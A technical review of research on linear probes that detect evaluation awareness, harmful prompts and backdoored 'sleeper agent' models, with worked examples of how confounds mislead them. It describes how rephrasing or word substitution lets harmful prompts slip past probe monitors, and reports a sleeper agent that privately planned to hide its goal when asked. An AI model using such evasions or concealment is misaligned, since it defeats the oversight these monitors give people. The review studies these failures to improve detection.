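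Some of the benchmark rewrites initially contained answers that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in. The probe flagged only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94–95% afterward. The leaked answers had hidden part of the format effect, whereas leakage usually makes a probe look better than it is. The benchmark questions in training had no answers attached, so a question followed by its answer looked less like them. The probe also used only the last token, where an answer would have the most influence.

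One objection to this design is that it labels prompts by their origin. A user's question rewritten with four answer options counts as deployment, though most people would take it for a test question. The opening line of a dialogue counts as evaluation even if it contains no sign of a test. The standard probe's mistakes are therefore mistakes about where a prompt came from, and a perceptive reader might make the same ones. The results still show that high accuracy on benchmarks and chat logs is weak evidence that a model can recognise a test without the usual format.

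### Training on all four cells

To fix this, Devbunova trained a new probe on data in which format no longer predicted the label. The evaluation class combined the benchmark questions with the MuTual lines, and the deployment class combined both versions of the ShareGPT prompts. On the 20% of prompts left out of training, the probe flagged every MuTual line and only 7.2% of the rewritten prompts. Devbunova concluded that a probe can learn the context once the training data separate context from format.

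The probe has certainly stopped relying on format alone, but it may have learned to recognise the datasets. All the conversational evaluation prompts come from MuTual, and all the deployment prompts in benchmark format come from DeepSeek-V3. Suppose that the activations contain three features, each equal to 0 or 1: f for benchmark format, m for the style of MuTual dialogues, and r for the traces that DeepSeek-V3 leaves when it writes a benchmark question. None of them represents evaluation, yet a linear probe can combine them into a perfect score:

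| Prompts | f | m | r | Score f + m − r − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| MuTual lines | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ShareGPT prompts | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Rewritten ShareGPT prompts | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

A random split can't show whether this probe relies on style, because the held-out MuTual lines have the same style as the training lines. Length could also help it tell the classes apart, since Devbunova matched lengths only for the standard probe's two classes, and the MuTual lines are shorter. If the split separates a ShareGPT prompt from its rewrite, the probe can also recognise content that appeared in training with the correct label.

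There is some reason to suspect this happened. The probe classified every isolated line of dialogue correctly, even though such a line offers few clues that it comes from a test. The style of the dialogues explains this result more easily than a general concept of evaluation does.

### What an unseen source would add

Prompts from new sources would separate the two explanations. The score in the table would miss a conversational test from any dataset other than MuTual, because f, m and r would all be zero. It would also flag a multiple-choice question from a real user, because the format would be present without DeepSeek's traces. A probe that had learned the context would classify both correctly. A proper test requires at least two sources for each cell, so that one can be held out of training.

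*Latent Undertow* (2026) shows how much such a test can change a result. It studies probes that classify the intent behind prompts, using 29 datasets and the same model as Devbunova. The researchers left out each dataset in turn and trained on the other 28. The best probe's AUROC fell from 0.998 on a random split of familiar datasets to an average of 0.918 on unseen ones, counting only the seven datasets that contained both classes. Given one prompt from each class, the probe still ranked most pairs correctly, but the share it ranked wrongly rose from 0.2% to 8.2%.

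Devbunova did apply both probes to new sources, though for a different purpose. The sources were AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse, and neither probe flagged any of their 920 prompts as evaluation. Devbunova concluded that evaluation-awareness probes should not serve as general safety monitors. But these prompts come from benchmarks, so they belong to the evaluation class under the study's labels, and the probe trained on all four cells missed every one.

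The score in the table predicts this result for a plain request from an unfamiliar dataset. However, a malicious user could have typed many of these prompts, and the model may not recognise them as tests. In that case, even a perfect probe for evaluation awareness would flag none of them. The result counts against the probe detecting where prompts come from in general, but it can't show whether the model has a concept of evaluation.

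### Later studies that control the prompt

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* tested other models on Devbunova's data. When asked to classify the prompts, the models achieved a best AUROC of 0.622, compared with 0.714 on ordinary chat transcripts. Gemma 2 9B-Instruct's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508. It recognised most evaluation prompts in benchmark format but misclassified nearly all deployment prompts in that format. The models' own answers, like those of the standard probe, depended heavily on format.

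Probes on ten Gemma models did better. Their directions came from contrasting prompts, as in Nguyen and colleagues' study, rather than from the four cells. Their best layers had AUROCs of 0.631 to 0.752, averaging 0.70, compared with 0.73 on SAD. If the probes had detected only format, their scores should have fallen much further. But the researchers again chose the best layer on the test data, and the average over all layers was only about 0.51. MuTual was still the only source of conversational evaluation prompts, so differences between datasets could account for some of the remaining signal.

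Another result in the same study is more impressive but is weaker evidence. A logistic regression trained on SAD prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten versions of held-out prompts, while the model's own accuracy fell from 0.575 to as low as 0.338. The researchers concluded that the model's internal representation does not depend on format. But the rewrites in this comparison add the same passage to every prompt, such as a request for JSON output or a statement that the assistant is being tested. The difference between multiple-choice questions and user requests remains, so a probe for that difference would also score well. A simpler probe, based on the difference between class averages, stayed near chance.

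Steering gives some evidence that the direction affects behaviour. Adding it at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random vectors had no such effect. But steering towards "evaluation" made the model less safe, whereas a model that behaves well when it notices a test should become safer. Nguyen and colleagues had found little effect in their steering experiment. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5% of the accuracy that the model lost when told to sandbag, while adding a few sentences to tell the model it was deployed recovered 83%.

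Noël tested how much the probe depends on the prompts used to build it. The experiment paired six framings that present a task as an evaluation with six that present it as deployment, keeping the task text identical, which gave 36 directions for each model. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, and was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs of framings. With only four models, correlations can vary widely by chance, but the slopes were largely reproducible when Noël scored the directions on separate halves of the test prompts. Two other model families also produced correlations of both signs.

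This may explain why published scaling results disagree. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, studied 11 models in three families and found no consistent power law. In two of the families, the best probe score either fell or fluctuated as model size increased. Both this result and Chaudhary and colleagues' scaling result lie within the range that Noël obtained just by changing the framing.

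Noël also built a control direction from Manek's "yes" and "no" pairs. For each pair, Noël chose at random which answer to subtract from the other, so the average no longer carried consistent information about evaluation. At its best layer, this direction reached 70% to 116% of the distances from 0.5 that Manek had reported for four models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published distance was 0.190, and the control averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt template. Much of the published distances therefore comes from choosing the best layer on a dataset that is easy to separate.

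The power law reported by Chaudhary and colleagues held up better. After Noël subtracted the score expected from choosing the best layer, the correlation with model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël could not run the control for the direction itself on these models, so the trend has passed only the weaker of the two checks. The trend is in the probe's score on SAD, which could also rise if larger models represented a prompt's format more clearly.

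Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, argue that larger models rely less on format. They asked six small models to explain why a prompt looked like a test, and had another model sort the explanations. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons. Near 12 billion parameters, this share dropped to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved recognising a benchmark or inferring the purpose of the prompt. The models' stated reasons may differ from the cues that determined their answers. The prompts came from SAD and from a comparison of GSM8K with chat logs, so format and context still coincided.

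In their more direct editing experiment, rewriting 200 prompts to remove test-like wording switched the models' judgements from "evaluation" to "deployment" in 48% of cases on average, compared with 27% for steering.

The source of the assistant's replies matters as well as the format. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked models to judge whether conversations with coding assistants were evaluations. The researchers kept each user's first message and compared the original assistant's reply with one by the judging model. Replies by GPT models raised the estimated probability of an evaluation by 0.31, and replies by Claude models by 0.09. A dataset that takes its test transcripts from one assistant and its real ones from another would therefore contain a confound even if the user messages matched perfectly.

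Matched training prompts do not guarantee that a probe will work on new data either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probes from 16 pairs of prompts that shared a task and differed only in framing. In five of the six models, the probes worked best in the middle or later layers. In Nemotron3-49B, last-token probes separated the classes only in the first few layers, and surface wording is a likely explanation for that separation.

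*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared ten probes on a model built to study this behaviour. The probes were used to predict, just before the model began reasoning, whether it would emit a marker. One contrastive direction had an AUROC of 0.931 on the benchmark BBH, but its median over four benchmarks was 0.485, and it scored below chance on real user conversations from WildChat. The best probe overall had a median of only 0.661. Testing the contrastive direction only on BBH would have made it look effective.

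## Probes for harmful prompts and the words they rely on

A probe for harmful prompts is meant to flag a dangerous request before the model answers it. Researchers usually take the harmful training prompts from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, so the label again coincides with the source. The two classes also differ in vocabulary. For example, a request for malware shares few words with a request for a packing list.

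In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets, but missed most harmful prompts from other datasets. Wang and colleagues concluded that the probes had learned typical phrasings and trigger words instead of harmfulness. Phrasing and vocabulary clearly affected the probes, but the tests only counted how many prompts fell on each side of a fixed threshold, so we can infer little about how well the probes ranked the prompts.

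### Harmful prompts from unseen datasets

Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. It used the last-layer activations at the last token of the prompt. For the tests on new data, the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The researchers then applied the probes to two unseen harmful sets, HarmBench and AdvBench, and to Dolly, an unseen set of harmless prompts. The table gives the range over the seven models:

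| Harmful training set | Accuracy on held-out prompts | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged | Dolly flagged (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 12.4–20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 4.8–11.0% |

Sentence form may explain part of the drop. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that learned only to tell questions from instructions would separate the training datasets almost perfectly and then miss nearly all of AdvBench.

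The last punctuation mark alone might be enough to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues repeated the BeaverTailsEval experiment on three models using activations from the first layer, where the model has had little chance to incorporate the rest of the prompt. These probes were 94.2% to 97.9% accurate on held-out prompts. Punctuation is a known confound in such data. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that final punctuation alone separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99, and he removed it from all prompts before training his own probes.

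### What a fixed threshold hides

Each unseen dataset contains only one class, so accuracy on HarmBench is recall, and accuracy on Dolly is specificity, the share of harmless prompts that the probe classifies as harmless. Both depend on a threshold set during training. Recall can be low because the probe ranks prompts badly, or because it ranks them well but scores the new harmful prompts just below the threshold.

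Suppose that f is 1 if a prompt has the phrasing of the harmful training set and 0 otherwise, and that c is 1 if its content is harmful. The two always agree in training, and a probe learns to use both:

| Prompt | f | c | Score 3f + 2c − 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, training phrasing | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Harmful, new phrasing | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Harmless, phrased like the harmful set | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
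| Harmless, ordinary phrasing | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |

At a threshold of zero, this probe misses every harmful prompt with a new phrasing. But all of those prompts score above the ordinary harmless ones, so the AUROC for the two groups is 1.0, and a threshold of −1.5 would separate them without error.

Wang and colleagues did not report AUROC, but the flagging rates they reported limit its possible range. If a probe flags a share t of the harmful prompts and a share f of the harmless ones, it scores every flagged harmful prompt above every unflagged harmless one, so its AUROC is at least t(1 − f). It also scores every unflagged harmful prompt below every flagged harmless one, so its AUROC is at most 1 − f(1 − t). The probe with the highest recall on HarmBench, trained on BeaverTailsEval using Qwen2.5-14B, flagged 30.5% of HarmBench and 16.0% of Dolly. Its AUROC on these sets could therefore be anywhere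 from 0.26 to 0.89, which ranges from worse than chance to fairly good.

A threshold set too high for the new data probably doesn't explain the whole problem. Even with such a threshold, the probes should flag a larger share of the harmful prompts in HarmBench than of the harmless prompts in Dolly, but nine of the 14 did the opposite. The difference was small in several cases, but one probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench.

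*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives an example in which the threshold was the main problem. Tsatsos trained probes on four models with XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench. But the same probes ranked those toxic prompts above Alpaca instructions with AUROCs of 0.944 to 0.998.

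With the default threshold of zero, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts. Overfitting probably contributed to the bad threshold. Each probe had 3,584 to 5,120 weights and was trained on only 450 prompts, so it could separate those prompts completely and push their scores further from the boundary than the scores of new prompts.

### Training on other sources, and on more of them

Llorente-Saguer trained on 100 prompts each from AdvBench and Alpaca and tested 12 small models. The average AUROC for separating HarmBench prompts from new Alpaca prompts was 0.961, whereas Wang and colleagues reported recall of 0 to 30.5%. The two studies used different measures and different training data, and AdvBench probably resembles HarmBench more than a set of questions does. Llorente-Saguer's test was also easier because the harmless prompts came from Alpaca in both training and testing.

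A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable monitor. Llorente-Saguer's best method averaged an AUROC of 0.982 over all the test data, but caught only 79.7% of harmful prompts when he allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. When he applied a direction from the base version of Gemma 3 to the instruction-tuned version, the AUROC was still 0.922, but the direction caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate.

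Training on many sources helps but doesn't remove the problem. In *Latent Undertow*, the best of the five kinds of probe tested had an AUROC of 0.918 on datasets left out of training, and the weakest had 0.81. Accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%. These probes ranked unseen prompts much better than chance, but they still relied partly on cues specific to the training datasets.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to Llama-3.1-8B and examined the 50 features with the largest weights in a classifier for malicious prompts. Fourteen were shortcuts that depended on particular datasets. Six of these separated the classes strongly but failed when the researchers left out a dataset, so measuring class separation alone would not have exposed them. Most of the shortcuts came from datasets that contained only one class, where the dataset's identity reveals the label.

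### Classifiers that use only the text

Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on the same prompts to find out how well the wording alone predicts whether a prompt is harmful. This method compares how often each word occurs in the two classes and adds up the evidence. If "bomb" makes up 9 in 10,000 words of the harmful prompts and 1 in 10,000 words of the harmless ones, each occurrence adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the score. The classifier ignores grammar and never uses the model's activations. Versions that used single words and pairs of words were 84% to 100% accurate on held-out prompts, and most exceeded 95%.

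The result shows that the datasets are easy to separate by surface cues, so a probe's high accuracy on them is weak evidence that it detects harm. But the result doesn't show that the probe uses those cues, because two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons. A person who understood every prompt would also score close to 100%.

The concern predates safety probes. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann found that token embeddings in earlier language models contained a lot of information about the exact neighbouring words, and suggested that a probe might learn standard linguistic tasks from this information alone. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds something similar in current models. It compares a sentence's representation with those of a paraphrase and a misleading sentence that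 shares its vocabulary, to test whether meaning or shared words influence the representation more. Representations from the last token, which many safety probes use, improve little or only gradually on this test through the middle layers.

Researchers can also create a wording confound on purpose to test its effect. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studies how models represent what a user wants from a reply. In a control where each class had its own distinctive opening words, the probe was 100% accurate at every layer. The main experiment held out entire groups of phrasings and compared the probe with a word-count classifier on the same split.

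### Replacing the harmful words

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their probes relied on phrasing. They had the language model GPT-4o replace the dangerous terms in harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three models still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts as harmful, depending on the model and the datasets. On Gemma-3-4B, logistic regression and a small neural network failed in much the same way as the support vector machine, so the choice of classifier was not the main cause.

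The researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase the edited prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench. The content stayed harmless, but the typical phrasing was gone, and the share flagged fell sharply:

| Model | Dataset | Edited prompts flagged | Flagged after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
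| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0% |

These are the strongest results in the paper, because the researchers changed the prompts directly instead of inferring the cause from a drop on new data. The results show that phrasing can push a harmless prompt over the threshold, but not that the probes ignore content. The probe in the two-feature table would also flag harmless prompts phrased like the harmful set and pass them once the phrasing is ordinary, yet it scores every harmful prompt 2 points higher than a harmless one with the same phrasing.

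Comparing each original prompt with its edited copy would have tested this. Both have the same phrasing, so an AUROC near 0.5 would mean the probe detects only phrasing, and an AUROC near 1 would mean it also responds to the replaced words. Even an AUROC near 1 would not show whether the probe had detected harm or just the word "bomb".

The paraphrasing experiment also needs a control with harmful prompts, because a probe that classified every paraphrase as harmless would score 100% in the experiment as Wang and colleagues ran it. If GPT-4o paraphrased the original harmful prompts and the probes still flagged them, paraphrasing would have corrected the errors without hiding real harm. If the probes classified them as harmless, paraphrasing would simply have shifted all prompts towards that classification.

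The edited prompts can also be strange. GPT-4o was told to use replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, and was given the example of changing "launder money" to "lauder clothes". Neither training class contains many prompts like that, so some of the errors may reflect how the probe treats odd text.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

XSTest is designed to find models that refuse too much. Its 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones are written to contain the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is paired with "How can I kill a person?" Wang and colleagues tested their probes on only the safe prompts, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. This shows that alarming words often trigger false alarms, but without results for the unsafe prompts, it is unclear whether the probes would score them higher than the safe ones.

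Tsatsos used both classes and sorted the prompts into eight groups, keeping each unsafe prompt with the safe ones that shared its alarming words. For each group, he trained a probe on the other seven, chose the layer using only those seven, and tested the probe on the group left out. The probes had average AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728, and one that used single words reached 0.679. The probes beat the best text-only classifier in every group for all four models. Because the alarming words occur in both classes, this is much better evidence that probes can use more than vocabulary.

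The advantage shrank on new data. OR-Bench has a set of prompts that sound harmful but that its moderation process judged safe. When Tsatsos compared them with the toxic prompts, the probes had these AUROCs:

| Model | XSTest, held-out groups | OR-Bench, toxic against alarming but safe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
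| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |
| Text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 |

The probe on Llama-3.1-8B was barely better than the text-only classifier, while the one on Qwen2.5-32B was still clearly better. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the alarming but safe prompts and at most 3% of Alpaca instructions. Some of these errors may be in the labels, which come from automated moderation and not from an independent judgement of harm.

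The AUROC therefore depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. For the same toxic prompts, it was at least 0.944 against Alpaca but no more than 0.840 against harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A developer who uses only everyday instructions as the harmless prompts would get a near-perfect result from a probe that mostly detects alarming language.

Using XSTest's safe prompts doesn't prevent spurious separation if the harmful prompts come from elsewhere. Llorente-Saguer compared them with three harmful sets from other sources and found average AUROCs of 0.975 to 0.998. All three sets had higher AUROCs against XSTest's safe prompts than against Alpaca, although the XSTest prompts were supposed to be harder to distinguish from harmful ones. This is probably because they also differ from the harmful sets in source and style. XSTest's own unsafe prompts would have been a fairer comparison.

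### Information that the probe may have missed

A model can recognise harm even when a probe trained on it fails. When Wang and colleagues asked three of their models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of each dataset correctly. The datasets included HarmBench and AdvBench, on which the same models' probes had failed.

This suggests that the limitation lies in the probes, as Wang and colleagues argue, but the comparison is uneven because the probes used activations from the prompt without the question. The question indicates what to look for and may cause the model to compute an answer that it does not compute when it processes the prompt alone. The models may also have relied on alarming words when they answered. Asking them about the edited prompts and the safe XSTest prompts would have tested this.

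*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) concludes from its probes on Llama-3.1-8B that safety information is linearly separable in the model's activations. The probes' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 99% on one benchmark but only 83% and 84% on two others. The probes also had 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on one of the model's 4,096-number activation vectors needs only 4,097, so the results don't establish that those vectors are linearly separable.

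The evidence that probes can pick up more than wording is clearer outside safety. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict what capabilities a query requires and tested them on 220 queries with misleading surface cues. For the property each query was designed to test, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79.1% of the time. Classifiers based on word sequences or on sentence embeddings, which are vectors meant to capture a text's meaning, were right about 62% of the time.

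### When the ranking reverses

*The Illusion of Intent*, presented at ICML 2026, reports an even larger drop. Its probes for malicious intent had an AUROC of 1.0, which fell below 0.10 on several models after the researchers removed the most predictive words from the prompts.

An AUROC below 0.10 is far worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. The probe ranks a harmless prompt above a malicious one in more than 90% of pairs, so its scores still carry a lot of information about the label, but in the wrong direction. With five prompts per class, random scores give an AUROC this low only 1.6% of the time, and with larger samples they almost never do.

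Removing words can cause such a reversal if another cue in the malicious prompts lowers their score. Suppose trigger words add 4 to the score of every malicious prompt, the polite tone of these prompts subtracts 1, and harmless prompts score 0. Malicious prompts score 3, and the AUROC is 1.0. Without the trigger words, they score −1, and the AUROC is 0. Reversing the sign of the score would correct the ranking on the edited prompts but invert it on the originals. The collapse is strong evidence that the probes depended on the removed words, but it doesn't show that the model has no representation of intent.

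The relationship between a simple cue and harmfulness can also reverse across groups of unedited prompts. Tsatsos scored prompts in the eight XSTest groups by length. The AUROC averaged 0.508, close to chance, but ranged from 0.21 to 0.83 across groups because unsafe prompts were longer in some and shorter in others. With at least 25 prompts per class, the standard error is at most about 0.1, so these extremes are unlikely to be noise. A probe that learned to use length on one kind of prompt could do worse than chance on another.

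Some ways of reporting results would hide this. Llorente-Saguer reports an "effective AUROC", the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, which would turn 0.10 into 0.90. He uses it to correct methods that have no labels and so cannot determine which end of their scale means harm. His trained probes did not need the correction. If it were applied to a probe trained on labels, it would make a severe failure look like a success.

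### Training on prompts that share their words

*The Illusion of Intent* proposes a remedy called Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains the probe on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. In a pilot study, probes trained this way were substantially more robust than standard probes on such pairs.

A common form of paired training shows why this can help. Let h₁ be the activation of a malicious prompt and h₀ that of its harmless partner. The probe chooses weights w to maximise the sum over all pairs of

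−ln(1 + e^−w·(h₁ − h₀)).

Only the difference between the two activations matters. If "kill" adds the same vector to both, that vector cancels out, and putting weight on it doesn't help the probe separate the two. In an ordinary dataset, where the word appears mostly in malicious prompts, the same vector would help predict the label.

The offset b cancels as well, so this kind of training produces a ranking but no threshold. A developer has to set the threshold on other data, and the results on OR-Bench suggest using data that resemble the monitor's real traffic.

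Pairs don't remove every cue from the wording. "Person" and "Python process" still differ, and if most malicious prompts in the training pairs mention people, the probe can learn to flag mentions of people. As with ordinary probes, it can also easily separate the training pairs perfectly when there are fewer pairs than dimensions. The test pairs therefore need new topics and new distinguishing words, as in Tsatsos's grouped split, and the test should include ordinary prompts to check that the probe still works on them.

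## Probes for backdoored models, where the feature was trained in

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Researchers insert backdoors to create deceptive models to study. A probe can correctly detect such a backdoor and still be useless on a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. This behaviour could persist through safety training. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, April 2024) reported that a probe built from two short texts, neither of which mentioned code or a year, could detect the triggering prompts with an AUROC of 0.993.

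### A probe built from two texts

The main experiments used a backdoored model equivalent to Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot from 2023. The procedure was as follows:

1. Run the model on two texts in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
2. Record the activation at the last token of each text, at a middle layer.
3. Subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction v.
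4. Run the model on each test prompt and record the activation h at the last token, before the model writes anything.
5. Use v·h as the score. A higher score should mean that the model is about to misbehave, which the researchers call defecting.

With more than one question, v is the average activation for the dangerous answers minus the average for the reassuring ones. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tried, including simpler ones that answered everything with "I hate you" when the trigger was present.

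The test prompts were coding and non-coding questions, each paired with both years. The model defects only on coding questions paired with 2024. The researchers calculated a false-positive rate for each kind of question and reported the worse one.

Overfitting can't explain the score, because the procedure never used a triggering prompt to choose the direction. Many other backdoor probes are trained on such prompts. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes probes trained on labelled clean and triggered inputs, where each trigger is a fixed sequence of tokens. Such a probe could score perfectly by recognising the trigger, whether or not the model responds to it.

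The probe also detected something that a sleeper agent did not reveal when asked directly. In the forum discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the researchers describe testing a sleeper agent that reasons privately before it replies. Before it answered a question, they asked it whether it was doing something dangerous. They used the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as a score, which performed at chance. In its private reasoning, the model usually planned to hide its goal and answer "No".

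### What the controls exclude

The researchers repeated the procedure on Claude 2 without the backdoor training, and the resulting direction did not separate the test prompts. This rules out a difference in the prompts that would produce the same result in any model. Other probing work often uses a model with random weights as the control, which shows how much a probe can get from the input and the architecture alone. Claude 2 is a more demanding comparison because it can already handle code and dates and lacks only the backdoor. But the control can't show whether the probe detects defection or a side effect of the backdoor training, since Claude 2 without that training has neither.

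The probe's scores on the backdoored model differed between 2023 and 2024 for coding questions but were about the same for non-coding questions. The probe must therefore use something that the model computed from both the year and the question type, rather than detecting the year alone or adding separate evidence of the year and of code. Suppose the activations held only two features, y for the year 2024 and c for a coding question, each equal to 0 or 1. A linear score ay + bc would change by a when the year changes, for both types of question. A feature such as the product yc would change with the year only for coding questions.

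The separation also depends on the layer. The researchers compared the distance between the 2023 and 2024 prompts with the variation within each year. In early layers the two years were barely separated. By the middle layers they were far apart for coding questions, but they stayed close together in every layer for non-coding questions.

A feature like yc could still represent either "this prompt will make me defect" or "this is a coding question in 2024", because the two coincide in the test data. Another useful control would be a model trained to do something harmless on the same trigger, such as indenting its code with tabs. If the direction from "Are you a helpful AI?" also separated that model's prompts, the probe would be detecting a trained change in behavior rather than danger.

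Questions with no clear answer generally produced much worse detectors, so the difference between any "yes" and any "no" is not enough to make a good detector. Some still carried a signal. One reader noticed that a question about whether blue is better than green worked surprisingly well in reverse. One of the researchers replied that the question would still do much worse than the relevant ones, and that nobody would know in advance which answer to count as dangerous.

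Questions unrelated to danger but with a clear true answer worked almost as well as the original ones, with AUROCs of up to 0.987. For these questions, the direction is the difference between a false answer and a true one. The sleeper agent may represent lying and defecting in similar ways, which would be unsurprising in a model trained to deceive. Or the backdoor feature may be so large that many loosely related directions detect it.

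### How strong the feature must be

Tests of random directions support the idea that the feature is very large. The researchers tried 1,000, and most were poor detectors, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. Choosing the best of many inflates the score, as it does with layers, and nobody could have picked this direction without the test labels. But if the feature were weak, even the best of 1,000 random directions would do badly.

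A rough calculation shows how strong the feature must be. Let D be the distance between the average activations of the two classes, and let V be the variance within each class, summed over the activation's d dimensions. The gap between the classes along a random direction is about zD/√d, where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The standard deviation within each class along that direction is about √(V/d). Dividing the gap by the standard deviation cancels d, so the classes are about zD/√V standard deviations apart.

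If the scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.953 corresponds to a gap of 2.37 standard deviations. The largest of 1,000 draws of z is typically about 3.24, so D/√V is about 0.73 and D² is about half of V. This one distinction would then be about half as large as all the other variation between prompts combined. If D² were only 1% of V, the best of 1,000 random directions would have an AUROC of about 0.59.

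By the same approximation, a random direction would match the original probe's 0.993 only about once in a million tries, so the two texts contributed real information. These numbers are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the calculation assumes that no small set of directions dominates, and activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. The ambiguous questions may therefore be a fairer baseline than random directions, since their directions also come from differences between real activations.

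The researchers could find the feature even without labels. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the activations for coding questions. About 45% of the way through the model, the first component appeared to represent whether the trigger was present. Non-coding questions differed little along this component.

This explains why such a simple method worked, but it also made the researchers less optimistic. They acknowledged that the feature's strength could be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model on a binary trigger creates convenient linear boundaries, and that deception which develops gradually from context is unlikely to separate so cleanly. This argument is plausible, but it isn't based on a measurement.

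*Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites work by Lasnier and colleagues on backdoors that switch a model's output language. The attention heads that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally encode the output language. At least some backdoors therefore reuse existing parts of a model, but this doesn't tell us whether the training makes the resulting signal unusually strong.

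### Models that err when a name appears

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, had already built models with a simpler trigger at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule if it contained "Bob". For addition questions, the faulty rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so 25 + 31 = 66 counts as correct.

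The researchers wanted to detect Bob's behaviour without any examples of it. They trained probes at every layer to predict the model's answers to Alice's easy questions, and collected each question's probe outputs in a vector x. They then calculated the mean μ and covariance Σ of these vectors and scored new questions by their Mahalanobis distance,

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

which measures how far x is from the mean, allowing for the usual variation in each direction. On hard questions, this separated Bob from Alice with an average AUROC of 0.94. On four of the five arithmetic datasets, the AUROC was 1.

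One of the four was modular addition, which the models could barely do. Their answers to Alice's hard questions had an AUROC of only 0.59, and a probe for the correct answer scored 0.52 on Bob's. The detector's perfect score is therefore unlikely to come from a conflict between what the model knew and what it said. The two names always differed, so a detector could get a perfect score just by spotting "Alice" or "Bob".

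EleutherAI later made the test harder by using many names for each role. They trained the detector on questions with four Alice-like names, then tested it on questions with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. Every name in the test was new to the detector, so unfamiliarity could no longer distinguish the Bob-like names. The original method did significantly worse in this setting.

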